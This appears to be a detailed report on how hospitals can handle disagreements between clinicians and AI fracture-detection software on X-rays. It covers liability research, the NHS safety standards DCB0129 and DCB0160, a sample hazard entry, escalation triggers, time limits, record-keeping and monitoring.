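*Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* reports a survey of staff at Lillebaelt Hospital in Denmark about the fracture-detection software RBfracture in June and July 2025. The 56 respondents included doctors, specialist nurses and students. Twenty-one had more than ten years' experience of assessing X-rays, and 15 had less than one. Thirty-eight trusted the software to detect fractures correctly.

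Their trust in the software depended on its result. All but two said they felt more confident when it marked a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident ruling one out when it marked nothing, and 21 disagreed that it helped with this. This surprised the researchers, because developers usually set such software to avoid missing fractures even if that means more false alarms, which should make a negative result more reliable than a positive one.

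The Valenciennes figures support the researchers' reasoning, since the software there was right far more often when it cleared a disputed X-ray than when it flagged one. But the staff's caution also has some support, because when radiologists in Pauling and colleagues' study removed a fracture from their reading to match the AI, they were right only slightly more than half the time.

The published survey doesn't report what staff do when they disagree with the software, though it includes eight comments from staff that the result can't stand alone and has to be compared with the clinical assessment. Asked why they sometimes didn't use the software, 21 people cited the wait, 14 a lack of trust in the result and five their confidence in their own diagnosis. On evenings and weekends the hospital has one radiologist, who reports only urgent findings. A nurse who doubted a box the software drew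 on a wrist X-ray at 11 pm would therefore have little chance of a quick answer from radiology.

### Clinicians expect to take the blame

Fear of blame can also affect how a clinician responds to a disagreement with the AI. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes Shared CAIRE, a British project that used mock consultations to study how AI affects clinicians. The MPS Foundation paid for the project. Its parent, the Medical Protection Society, defends doctors against negligence claims, so it has an interest in who is liable.

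Experienced NHS clinicians each held three consultations with actors playing patients and had to decide whether to start insulin or advise a caesarean. Most consultations included simulated AI output that the researchers had prepared in advance. The researchers tested six arrangements, one of them without AI. The others ranged from plain risk figures to direct recommendations and a chatbot that had already talked to the patient.

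The researchers then interviewed the clinicians and surveyed the actors. They also asked other clinicians to judge from transcripts whether the decisions were acceptable. This imitated the Bolam test, the English legal standard based on whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the clinician did.

Disagreement worried both the clinicians and the actors. One clinician said that it "made me second guess myself quite a lot". Another felt some pressure to start insulin and, without the AI, would probably have continued with lifestyle changes. By contrast, in an Alan Turing Institute survey that Lawton and colleagues cite, 54% of 929 doctors said they would be confident ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. Doctors may find it easier to feel confident when answering a survey than with a patient in the room.

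Both groups also believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. When asked who would be responsible, several clinicians answered "Me". Lawton and colleagues think they are right under current UK law, and call the clinician a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for faults that a company or hospital helped to cause. NICE also holds that the person interpreting the X-ray is responsible for the final decision. In an NHS hospital, a patient would normally claim against the trust rather than the individual, but a clinician may still fear for their professional registration.

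Lawton and colleagues want regulators and hospitals to tell clinicians explicitly that they need not defer to an AI result they consider wrong. They argue that staff should not treat the software as a senior colleague, and that anyone working beyond their own expertise should ask a human colleague instead of relying on it. They would also limit AI to giving information, not recommending treatment, until the law makes it easier to hold manufacturers liable.

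The report warns hospitals that linking a diagnostic tool to a fixed protocol can in practice turn its output, such as a box on an X-ray, from information into a recommendation. Winterswijk's trial came close to this, because patients with a negative result went home. Such a rule saves time, but a radiographer who disagrees with the software must also depart from the hospital's routine.

The project is limited as evidence about fractures because decisions about insulin or childbirth depend partly on what the patient wants and often have no single correct answer. A bone is either broken or not, and a later scan can usually show which. So a clinician who overrules fracture software can be proved wrong in a way that the clinicians in these consultations could not, which might strengthen the fear of blame.

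### How mock jurors judge an overruled alert

American experiments suggest that this fear is reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. According to Lawton and colleagues, such research shows that jurors consider it more reasonable to accept even an unusual AI recommendation than to reject one.

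In another experiment, published in NEJM AI in May 2025, researchers presented two invented lawsuits over missed findings, one a brain bleed and the other a chest abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which didn't mention AI. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* reports that there were 1,334 participants, and that when the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% judged against the radiologist. AZmed sells fracture software, so it isn't a neutral source, but Bernstein, one of the researchers, similarly warned that missing something the AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

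Participants judged the radiologist less harshly if they learned how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This gives hospitals another reason to keep their own figures on the AI's errors. In Valenciennes, only about one in six of the AI's boxes that contradicted the emergency doctor was right. A juror who knew that might think it reasonable for a doctor to dismiss one.

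The order of reading also matters to jurors. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a trial, later published in Nature Health, in which 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug. Penn State Health's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) adds that the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

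Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports how participants judged a radiologist who missed a bleed on a scan. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The figure was 53% when the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI result and again afterwards. The radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient came to the same harm in both versions, so the extra reading reduced blame for the radiologist but did not help the patient.

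In both radiology experiments, participants judged a radiologist who had missed something serious. They were not asked about cases where a clinician correctly dismisses a false alarm, because those don't lead to lawsuits. A missed wrist fracture would also probably provoke less anger than brain damage. In England, a judge decides negligence cases without a jury and relies on expert witnesses, who may know better than the public how often such software is wrong.

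### Needless scans and silent overrides

A nurse practitioner may be fairly sure that a box the AI has drawn on a wrist X-ray is a false alarm. If she dismisses it and is wrong, the marked image will count against her. If she orders a CT scan and it shows nothing, few people will criticise her, although the patient has had extra radiation and a longer wait. Lawton and colleagues worry about this kind of defensive medicine, in which clinicians follow the AI to protect themselves.

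There seem to be no figures for how many scans clinicians order after a fracture alert because they fear blame. The eight CT or MRI scans of patients with false alarms at Kettering may have been done for other reasons. A scan can also be the right response to real doubt, particularly at the hip or scaphoid, so counting scans would not show which ones were defensive.

Fear of a lawsuit can also lead a clinician to leave a dismissed alert out of the notes. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on stress in the profession, cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which just over half named this fear as a source of stress. A note such as "AI box seen, old fracture, not tender" proves that the clinician saw the alert and rejected it, so writing nothing may feel safer. But the article also notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on stored images. Without a note, a court may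 see the AI's box but not the clinician's good reasons for dismissing it.

The patient may not hear about the disagreement either. In one of the Shared CAIRE consultations, the AI suggested a vaginal birth and the clinician disagreed. The clinician deliberately kept the disagreement from the patient, believing it would make the consultation harder. Lawton and colleagues would generally leave such decisions to the clinician's discretion, because news of a disagreement might worry the patient. Their reasoning is less convincing for a possible fracture, because the patient needs to know when to come back.

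### Is it better to read first?

If staff read the X-ray first, as NICE suggests, the Royal Osteoporosis Society's objection has some force, because the hospital seems to be paying for a second opinion on work it has already done.

The Leipzig study is the best evidence that a second opinion from AI can add something after a complete first reading. Its trainees always read first, and the AI still reduced the fractures they missed by 22% and raised their overall accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The researchers describe the benefit as limited, and whether it justifies the price is less certain.

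The society's objection is stronger if the hospital bought the software to save time. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, describe the dilemma of a clinician who has to approve an AI result. Checking everything repeats much of the work the AI was supposed to save, while checking less means giving up some control over a decision for which the clinician may still be blamed. A clinician who reads the image before seeing the AI result accepts the extra work. For a single wrist X-ray this adds little, because the treating clinician would normally look at the image anyway and often has to wait several minutes for the AI. At Lillebaelt, fewer than half of the respondents thought the software saved them time.

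Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect against automation bias. The student radiographers in the Ulster experiment also answered first, and wrong advice still made them less accurate. Reading first may even make people more likely to reject correct advice, if they defend an answer because they have already given it. None of these experiments directly compared reading before and after seeing the AI's answer with the same software and images, so the size of either effect is unknown.

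Staff who read the X-ray first may also never see the AI result. At Lillebaelt, if someone already had the X-ray open when the analysis finished, the AI's boxes did not appear until they closed and reopened the image.

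## What an escalation protocol should settle before the AI is switched on

Clinicians accept some wrong AI results and reject some correct ones, and experience only partly prevents these errors. A hospital therefore needs a rule for disagreements that doesn't depend on how sure one person feels at the time. English hospitals can include the rule in the assessment of possible harm to patients that national safety standards already call for before new clinical software is used.

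### Two safety standards

DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use them. Both standards require the organisation to keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the system could harm a patient, how likely and how severe each one is, and what reduces the risk. The organisation uses the log to write a safety case, a report explaining why the system is safe enough to use. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, reviews the risks and signs the system off.

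The company must send its safety case report to the hospital. Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains in the guide *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the report covers any controls the company is handing over to the hospital. With fracture software, one of these is likely to be that a clinician checks every result. That may be all the company needs to specify, but the hospital still has to decide what happens when the clinician disagrees with a result.

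The current versions of the clinical risk management standards are DCB0129 4.2 and DCB0160 3.2, both from 2018. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official page for DCB0160, still listed it as active in July 2026. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September. The background document, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, explains that hospitals must "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than having to comply. Recent legislation allows future versions to be binding. Focus groups for the review said that the standards lack rules on AI and that current ways of enforcing them are insufficient. An NHS guide for adopters is firmer and tells them not to adopt technology that fails the standards.

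The standards may not cover every fracture product. Shahidipour writes that they apply to medical software that is part of a health IT system, but not to standalone medical software. A program that takes X-rays from the hospital's archive and returns marked copies seems to be part of such a system, though a supplier might disagree. NHS England has also asked in its questionnaire whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all.

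NICE allows the four fracture products only if they meet NHS England's criteria for digital technology, which include clinical safety. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, by Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, followed five NHS hospitals that set out to introduce software for finding spinal fractures on CT scans. Only two asked for paperwork on those criteria during their data-protection approval.

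### A sample hazard entry

DCB0160 lets each hospital set its own scale for rating risk. The entry below uses the scale from the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*. That scale combines likelihood and severity into a score from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable). The entry's ratings are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | AI and clinician disagree about an X-ray and no route is defined |
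| Causes | No definition of a disagreement; nobody named to decide at night; no rule for doubtful results; AI result arrives after the clinician has closed the image |
| Harm | Fracture goes untreated and heals badly or needs a bigger operation; patient with a broken hip keeps walking on it; healthy limb stays in a cast |
| Existing controls | Clinician examines the patient; radiologist or reporting radiographer writes a definitive report |
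| Risk now, most fractures | Likelihood medium, severity considerable: 3 |
| Risk now, hip | Likelihood low, severity major: 3 |
| New controls | Written trigger for a call; named decision-maker on every shift; time limit; safe treatment until the answer comes; record of both readings; named person for recalls |
| Risk afterwards, most fractures | Likelihood low, severity considerable: 2 |
| Risk afterwards, hip | Likelihood very low, severity major: 2 |

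"Considerable" on this scale includes a severe injury to one patient who should recover in the short term, and "major" includes a single death. The missed hip fracture in the English negligence claims shows why the hip needs its own line. A score of 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical, and it would be hard to justify leaving a phone number missing on that basis. A score of 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit.

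Likelihood here means the likelihood of harm. A clinical safety officer who rated the likelihood of a disagreement instead would have to enter "very high", since a busy department will have several a day, and the score for most fractures would rise to 4. Counting the definitive report as a strong control when it takes a week to arrive is the opposite mistake, because it scores the risk too low. The lower scores in the last two rows are predictions until the hospital has figures to support them.

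### What counts as a disagreement

NICE's *Recommendations* leave each hospital to define a disagreement. The cases suggest counting an AI result as a disagreement if acting on it would change what happens to the patient. By that test, a box on a different bone from the one the clinician thinks is broken counts, but a single box around two obvious breaks in the same leg does not. Staff should never count a missing or "not available" result as agreement, because the AI has not given a reading.

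Doubtful results need their own rule. Suppose again that a quarter of patients have a fracture, that the clinician misses 10% of fractures and wrongly reports a fracture in 5% of patients without one, and that BoneView performs as it did in Gleamer's adult tests. If their errors are independent, 88 of every 1,000 patients will have a doubtful box on an X-ray that the clinician has called clear, but only two of them will have a fracture. Another 24 will have a doubtful box on an X-ray where the clinician has reported a fracture, and about 20 of them will have one.

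So a clinician who sees a fracture should not dismiss it because of a doubtful box, and a doubtful box is only weak evidence against a reading of no fracture. The figure of two is probably too low, because people often overlook the same fractures that the software marks as doubtful. It can't be higher than 22, the total number of fractures with a doubtful result in this example. Missed fractures in that range should not be ignored, but they are too few to justify ringing a radiologist every time.

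A protocol can set two responses to disagreement. If the AI draws a solid box on an X-ray that the clinician has called clear, there is a phone call while the patient is still there. Other disagreements go on a priority list for the next morning, and until then staff assume that any fracture the clinician has seen is real. Either the treating clinician or the radiographer should be able to request a call in any other case that worries them, and neither should be able to cancel the other's request.

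### Who decides, and who may overrule the software

No published English guidance specifies which role should settle a disagreement. NICE leaves the decision with the person interpreting the X-ray, who is already involved in the disagreement. The cases suggest it should go to someone who can open the image remotely and reads X-rays better than the person calling, rather than to a second nurse practitioner who happens to be free.

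In the daytime this could be the duty radiologist or a reporting radiographer. In the evening it might be a radiology trainee on call, supported by a consultant. A small urgent care centre with no radiology staff after 8 pm would need an agreement with a neighbouring hospital or its outside reporting company, which should cover a phone conversation as well as a written report. The rota should show a name and a number for every hour of the week, plus a backup, because the person on call may be busy with a major trauma case.

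If nobody answers in time, the more cautious reading should stand until somebody does. In the example above, treating every solid box as a fracture would put a splint on about 49 healthy people per 1,000, which is acceptable as a fallback but too wasteful to do routinely.

Guidance from radiology's professional bodies helps more with preparation than with the decision itself. The Royal College of Radiologists published *AI Deployment Fundamentals for Medical Imaging* in 2024, and its later advice covers staff training in overriding the software, and monitoring. Vijjhalwar and colleagues still found little detailed, practical guidance on getting AI approved and installed.

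Hospitals in the European Union will have a legal duty to decide who oversees the software. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that those people can disregard or override its output and remain aware of automation bias.

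According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Like IR(ME)R, the Act protects a clinician's freedom to reject the software's output but does not specify whom that clinician should be able to call.

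### How long the answer can take

The published standards set time limits for the definitive report but not for resolving a disagreement. A sensible limit depends on how a delay would affect the bone and whether staff can easily protect the limb in the meantime. The times below are proposals that a hospital's own orthopaedic surgeons and radiologists can change.

| Disputed injury | Answer due | Until then |
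|---|---|---|
| Hip, in someone who can't put weight on the leg | Before the patient leaves | No walking; pain relief |
| Any injury that may be due to abuse | Immediately | Patient stays; safeguarding procedure starts |
| Child's elbow | Before the patient leaves | Splint and sling |
| Scaphoid or rest of the wrist | 30 minutes, or noon the next day if nobody answers | Removable splint |
| Knee or ankle | 30 minutes, or noon the next day if nobody answers | Splint or boot; crutches |
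| Finger or toe that looks straight | Next working day | Strap to the neighbouring finger or toe |

A patient with a suspected wrist fracture can wait until noon the next day because a splint protects the wrist overnight, and the experts who advised NICE were worried about a delay of two weeks. If the suspicion proves false, a removable splint is also much less of a burden than a plaster cast, since the patient can take it off as soon as the hospital calls. Patients with a suspected hip fracture shouldn't wait at home, because no similar splint would protect the hip when they have to walk to the bathroom.

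### When to order a scan

A protocol can adopt NICE's existing advice to offer MRI or CT for a suspected hip fracture that the X-ray doesn't show, and to consider MRI as the first imaging test for a suspected scaphoid fracture. In both cases the trigger is the clinician's suspicion.

It is less clear whether a box alone should create that suspicion. At the hip it probably should if the patient has fallen and is in pain. NICE assumed in its economic model that people with a false alarm at the hip would have unnecessary surgery, but clinical experts told NICE that this was highly unlikely because an uncertain case would normally go for CT or MRI first. A false box at the hip would therefore usually lead to an extra scan. For a finger, a second X-ray view or a repeat examination will often be enough.

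For cases in between, the protocol can let the person who takes the call decide on the scan. Someone qualified then judges whether the radiation is justified for the patient, and a nervous clinician doesn't order a CT merely because the AI's box is on the record. MRI uses no ionising radiation, but some centres can't arrange it quickly, and NICE accepts that the choice of scan varies with local resources.

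### Patients and body parts to leave out

Hospitals must keep each product within its approved ages and body parts. The archive can enforce these limits automatically by not sending the image.

For other groups, NICE asks for caution rather than exclusion, and warns that using a product on an unsuitable patient could give false reassurance. Its list of conditions that affect bone includes osteoporosis, Paget's disease, myeloma, cancer that has spread to the bones, osteogenesis imperfecta and rickets. Excluding everyone with these conditions would rule out many older people with osteoporosis, whose fractures the software may be quite good at finding. A hospital could exclude patients with osteogenesis imperfecta, given the results at Great Ormond Street, and keep using the software for those with osteoporosis, with a warning that a negative result does not rule out a fracture.

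The X-ray request form needs a box for such conditions, so that the person using the software knows about them. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* also recommends separate criteria for each part of the body and a local test before use. A mark can merit attention even when the AI's average is low. The review cites a study of limb X-rays in which an AI model found 58% of avulsion fractures and radiologists found 30%. If the AI marks a tiny fragment where a ligament attaches, the person taking the call should look at it carefully.

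NICE warns that the software may be less accurate for people from ethnic minorities or poorer backgrounds if the companies trained it on too few X-rays from these groups. NICE tells clinicians to take this into account but can't say how large the difference might be. Only a hospital's own results, broken down by group, would show whether its protocol needs to change.

### What staff write down and what the patient hears

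NICE suggests reading the image before looking at the AI result, but nothing published requires staff to save that first reading separately. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether a clinician agreed with the software from the start or changed their reading to match it.

The record can be short. Before the AI result appears, the clinician enters "fracture", "no fracture" or "unsure", and where it hurts. The system adds the AI result, its time and the software version. If the two differ, the clinician records who took the call, when they answered, what they decided and why. A drop-down list with reasons such as "old fracture", "growth plate" and "extra bone" would save typing and make the entries easier to count.

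Relying on goodwill to collect these records is unlikely to work. Only one of the five hospitals that Vijjhalwar and colleagues studied routinely brought fractures to its learning meeting when the AI had found them but the radiology report had left them out. Software can do part of the work by comparing the clinician's first entry with the AI result and opening a register entry whenever they differ.

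NICE doesn't ask staff to tell patients when the AI and the clinician disagree, but the missed fractures in earlier cases are a good reason to tell any patient who leaves without a final answer. The clinician who examined the patient is best placed to explain it, in words such as "I can't see a break, but the computer has marked this bone, so a specialist will check it by noon tomorrow." The patient also needs a number to ring if no one calls.

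The protocol should also say who is responsible for recalling patients. The reporter who changes a reading should contact the holder of a named role in the emergency department, who should then confirm that the patient has heard. Leaving a message in an inbox is not enough. The protocol should specify what to do if two phone calls fail, perhaps a text message and a call to the family doctor, and a visit if a hip fracture is suspected.

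### When the software fails or changes

Fracture software can stop without anyone noticing, because an X-ray with no boxes looks much the same whether the program found nothing or never ran. The archive should display "AI not run" on images the program hasn't processed. Staff then return to the procedure the hospital used before the AI, so the hospital has to keep that procedure and the people needed for it available. If a delayed result arrives after the patient has left and shows a solid box that nobody has responded to, the case should go on the morning list, or to the person on call if the box is at the hip.

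NICE says it still needs evidence on failure rates and their causes. A hospital can contribute by logging every hour the software is down.

Slower changes are harder to notice. In *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) describe how an AI tool's performance can shift long after its introduction because the hospital buys a new scanner, the patients change or the company updates the software. They also cite research in which the accuracy of radiology AI fell by up to 24% on images from outside the developer's data. Before switching the AI on, a hospital could test it on several hundred of its own X-rays with known answers, and keep that set to test every update, because an update that draws more solid boxes will immediately change the number of calls.

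The contract should require the company to announce updates in advance. British regulation is moving in this direction. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, contains 44 recommendations. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* summarises several, including agreed plans for how a product may change, contracts that divide responsibility for risk controls, and staff training by healthcare providers. The government accepted all 44 on 6 October, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this changes no law immediately, so for now a hospital has to negotiate these terms itself.

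### How many calls to expect

An illustrative centre X-rays 80 patients a day for suspected fractures. If the software and the clinician disagree on 12% to 16% of them, the centre will have about 10 to 13 disagreements a day, or 3,500 to 4,700 a year. This range is realistic, since the French study of 4,475 adults found 13.5%. Calling a radiologist about every disagreement would take 96 to 128 minutes a day, assuming ten minutes each, including the radiologist's time to return to other work.

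The earlier example, in which a quarter of patients have a fracture, gives 14% if doubtful results count as negative. It can also show the effect of a wider or narrower trigger. The last row assumes that pressing on the spot the software marked hurts in 85% of real fractures but only 35% of false alarms, and both percentages are guesses.

| When staff call | Calls per 1,000 patients | Calls a day | Fractures missed by the clinician that lead to a call (of 25) |
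|---|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement, and any doubtful result | 229 | 18.3 | 23 |
| Any disagreement, doubtful counted as negative | 140 | 11.2 | 21 |
| Solid box, clinician sees no fracture | 70 | 5.6 | 21 |
| Solid box, clinician sees no fracture, patient tender there | 35 | 2.8 | 18 |

Moving from the second row to the third halves the calls without losing any of the 21 fractures. It removes the calls about the 71 patients in whom the clinician saw a fracture but the software didn't mark one with a solid box. These patients get treatment for a fracture anyway, but about 35 of them don't have one and will wear a splint until the report arrives.

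Requiring tenderness halves the calls again, but this time three more patients per 1,000, or about one every four days at this centre, would leave with an untreated fracture. They would wait overnight if their case still goes on the morning list, or as long as everyone else if it doesn't. A centre could use the tenderness rule for fingers and toes but call about every solid box on a hip, scaphoid or child's elbow.

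None of the triggers catches the two fractures per 1,000 that the clinician misses and the software doesn't mark at all. The real number is probably higher, because some fractures are hard for both to detect.

If the third row were the rule, the morning list would contain about 13 cases a day, which would take one reporter less than half an hour at two minutes each. If a quarter of the patients come after 8 pm, the person on call would get an average of 1.4 calls a night. Assuming patients arrive at random, about one night in four would have no calls, and about one in six would have three or more.

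### The wrist patient again

The invented warehouse worker with the sore wrist is now in a centre with this protocol. At 11:05 pm the nurse practitioner enters "no fracture" and "whole wrist mildly tender". Four minutes later the AI result appears, with a solid box on the scaphoid. She looks again and still sees no fracture.

Because the box is solid and the nurse practitioner has read the image as clear, she rings the radiology trainee on call at the neighbouring hospital. The trainee opens the unmarked image first, then the marked one, and sees a faint line that could be a crack or the edge of an overlapping bone. The trainee asks her to press the hollow at the base of the patient's thumb, and it is a little sore. At 11:25 they agree that they can't rule out a fracture.

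When a suspected scaphoid fracture remains unresolved, the rule is to fit a removable splint and get an MRI, which the trainee requests for later that week. The nurse practitioner tells the patient that she and the software read the X-ray differently, that a specialist wasn't sure, and that the department will ring by noon with the formal report. She records this along with her first reading.

In the morning the reporter reads her note, agrees that the X-ray is inconclusive and keeps the MRI booking. The department rings the patient. Three days later the scan shows an intact bone. The patient takes off the splint and goes back to work, and the register records that the AI was wrong.

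If the trainee had not answered by 11:39, the patient would still have gone home in a splint with a promise of news by noon, so the fallback mattered more for her than the call. The call is more useful for patients whose AI-drawn box the trainee can confidently dismiss, because they go home without a splint.

### Measuring whether it works

NICE says fracture clinic referrals and requests for further scans should be monitored to inform local protocols. In its evidence plan, NICE tells companies what else to collect nationally. A hospital needs some further figures to know whether its own escalation route works.

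The protocol should count disagreements by direction, because the software's false alarms and missed fractures have different causes and need different responses. If either count falls suddenly, comparing first readings with final ones would help show whether staff have begun to copy the software.

Time to resolution is most useful when reported as the share of calls answered within the limit, with days and nights counted separately. A weekly average would hide a Sunday when nobody answered. The same count should include calls that staff should have made but didn't, which can be found using the automatic register.

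The hospital should also record how often the AI and the clinician were each right. At least for a sample of cases, someone who has seen neither the AI result nor the first reading should judge this, since a reporter who has seen the AI's boxes may lean towards them. At 5.6 calls a day, a month provides about 170 cases. If the software is right in 30% of them, as in the example, that estimate will be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Separate figures for the ankle or the elbow would take much longer.

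For every recall, the register should record whether the software had marked the fracture and whether anyone had called about it. This separates software failures from failures in the escalation route.

Fractures that both readers miss need a different check. At this centre the software and the clinician would agree that an X-ray shows no fracture about 46 times a day. A second reporter could re-read 25 of these X-rays each month, chosen at random, or 300 a year. In the example, 0.3% of them contain a missed fracture, so the yearly sample would include about one. Four or five would be a reason to investigate. If the reporter found none, the hospital could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. Even 1% would be a missed fracture every two days, so the hospital should also review every patient who returns without being asked to.

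### Fatigue, cost and delay

Under the proposed rule, about 70% of the calls would be about healthy bones. After that many false alarms, people may stop taking the calls seriously, and a radiologist may start answering "it's fine" before opening the image. The best defence against this weakness is to keep the trigger narrow. If a centre also called about doubtful boxes on clear X-rays, as few as one in 40 of the extra patients would have a fracture. A protocol should let the hospital drop a trigger if its calls almost never lead to a fracture being found.

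The business case should include the cost of the calls as well as the software licence. NICE used a notional price of £1 per scan, which comes to £29,200 a year for this centre. Experts estimated set-up costs at between £1,200 and £120,000, and spreading £50,000 over five years would add about 34p to each scan. The calls would take roughly 340 hours of a specialist's time each year. At an assumed £100 an hour, they would cost £34,000, more than the software would at £1 per scan. The net cost may be much lower, because some of those conversations would have taken place without AI, as they did in Eindhoven before AI reduced them.

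A half-hour delay matters to a patient in pain and to a department trying to meet a four-hour target. The time limit keeps the wait short, and only about 7% of patients would need a call.

Writing a protocol would probably not delay the software. At the hospitals that Vijjhalwar and colleagues followed, data-protection approval took between five and 13 months from the signing of the contract, and the first scan came at least seven months after that. An emergency nurse practitioner, a radiographer, a radiologist and an orthopaedic surgeon could agree on a phone rota, a splint policy and a recall procedure well within that time.
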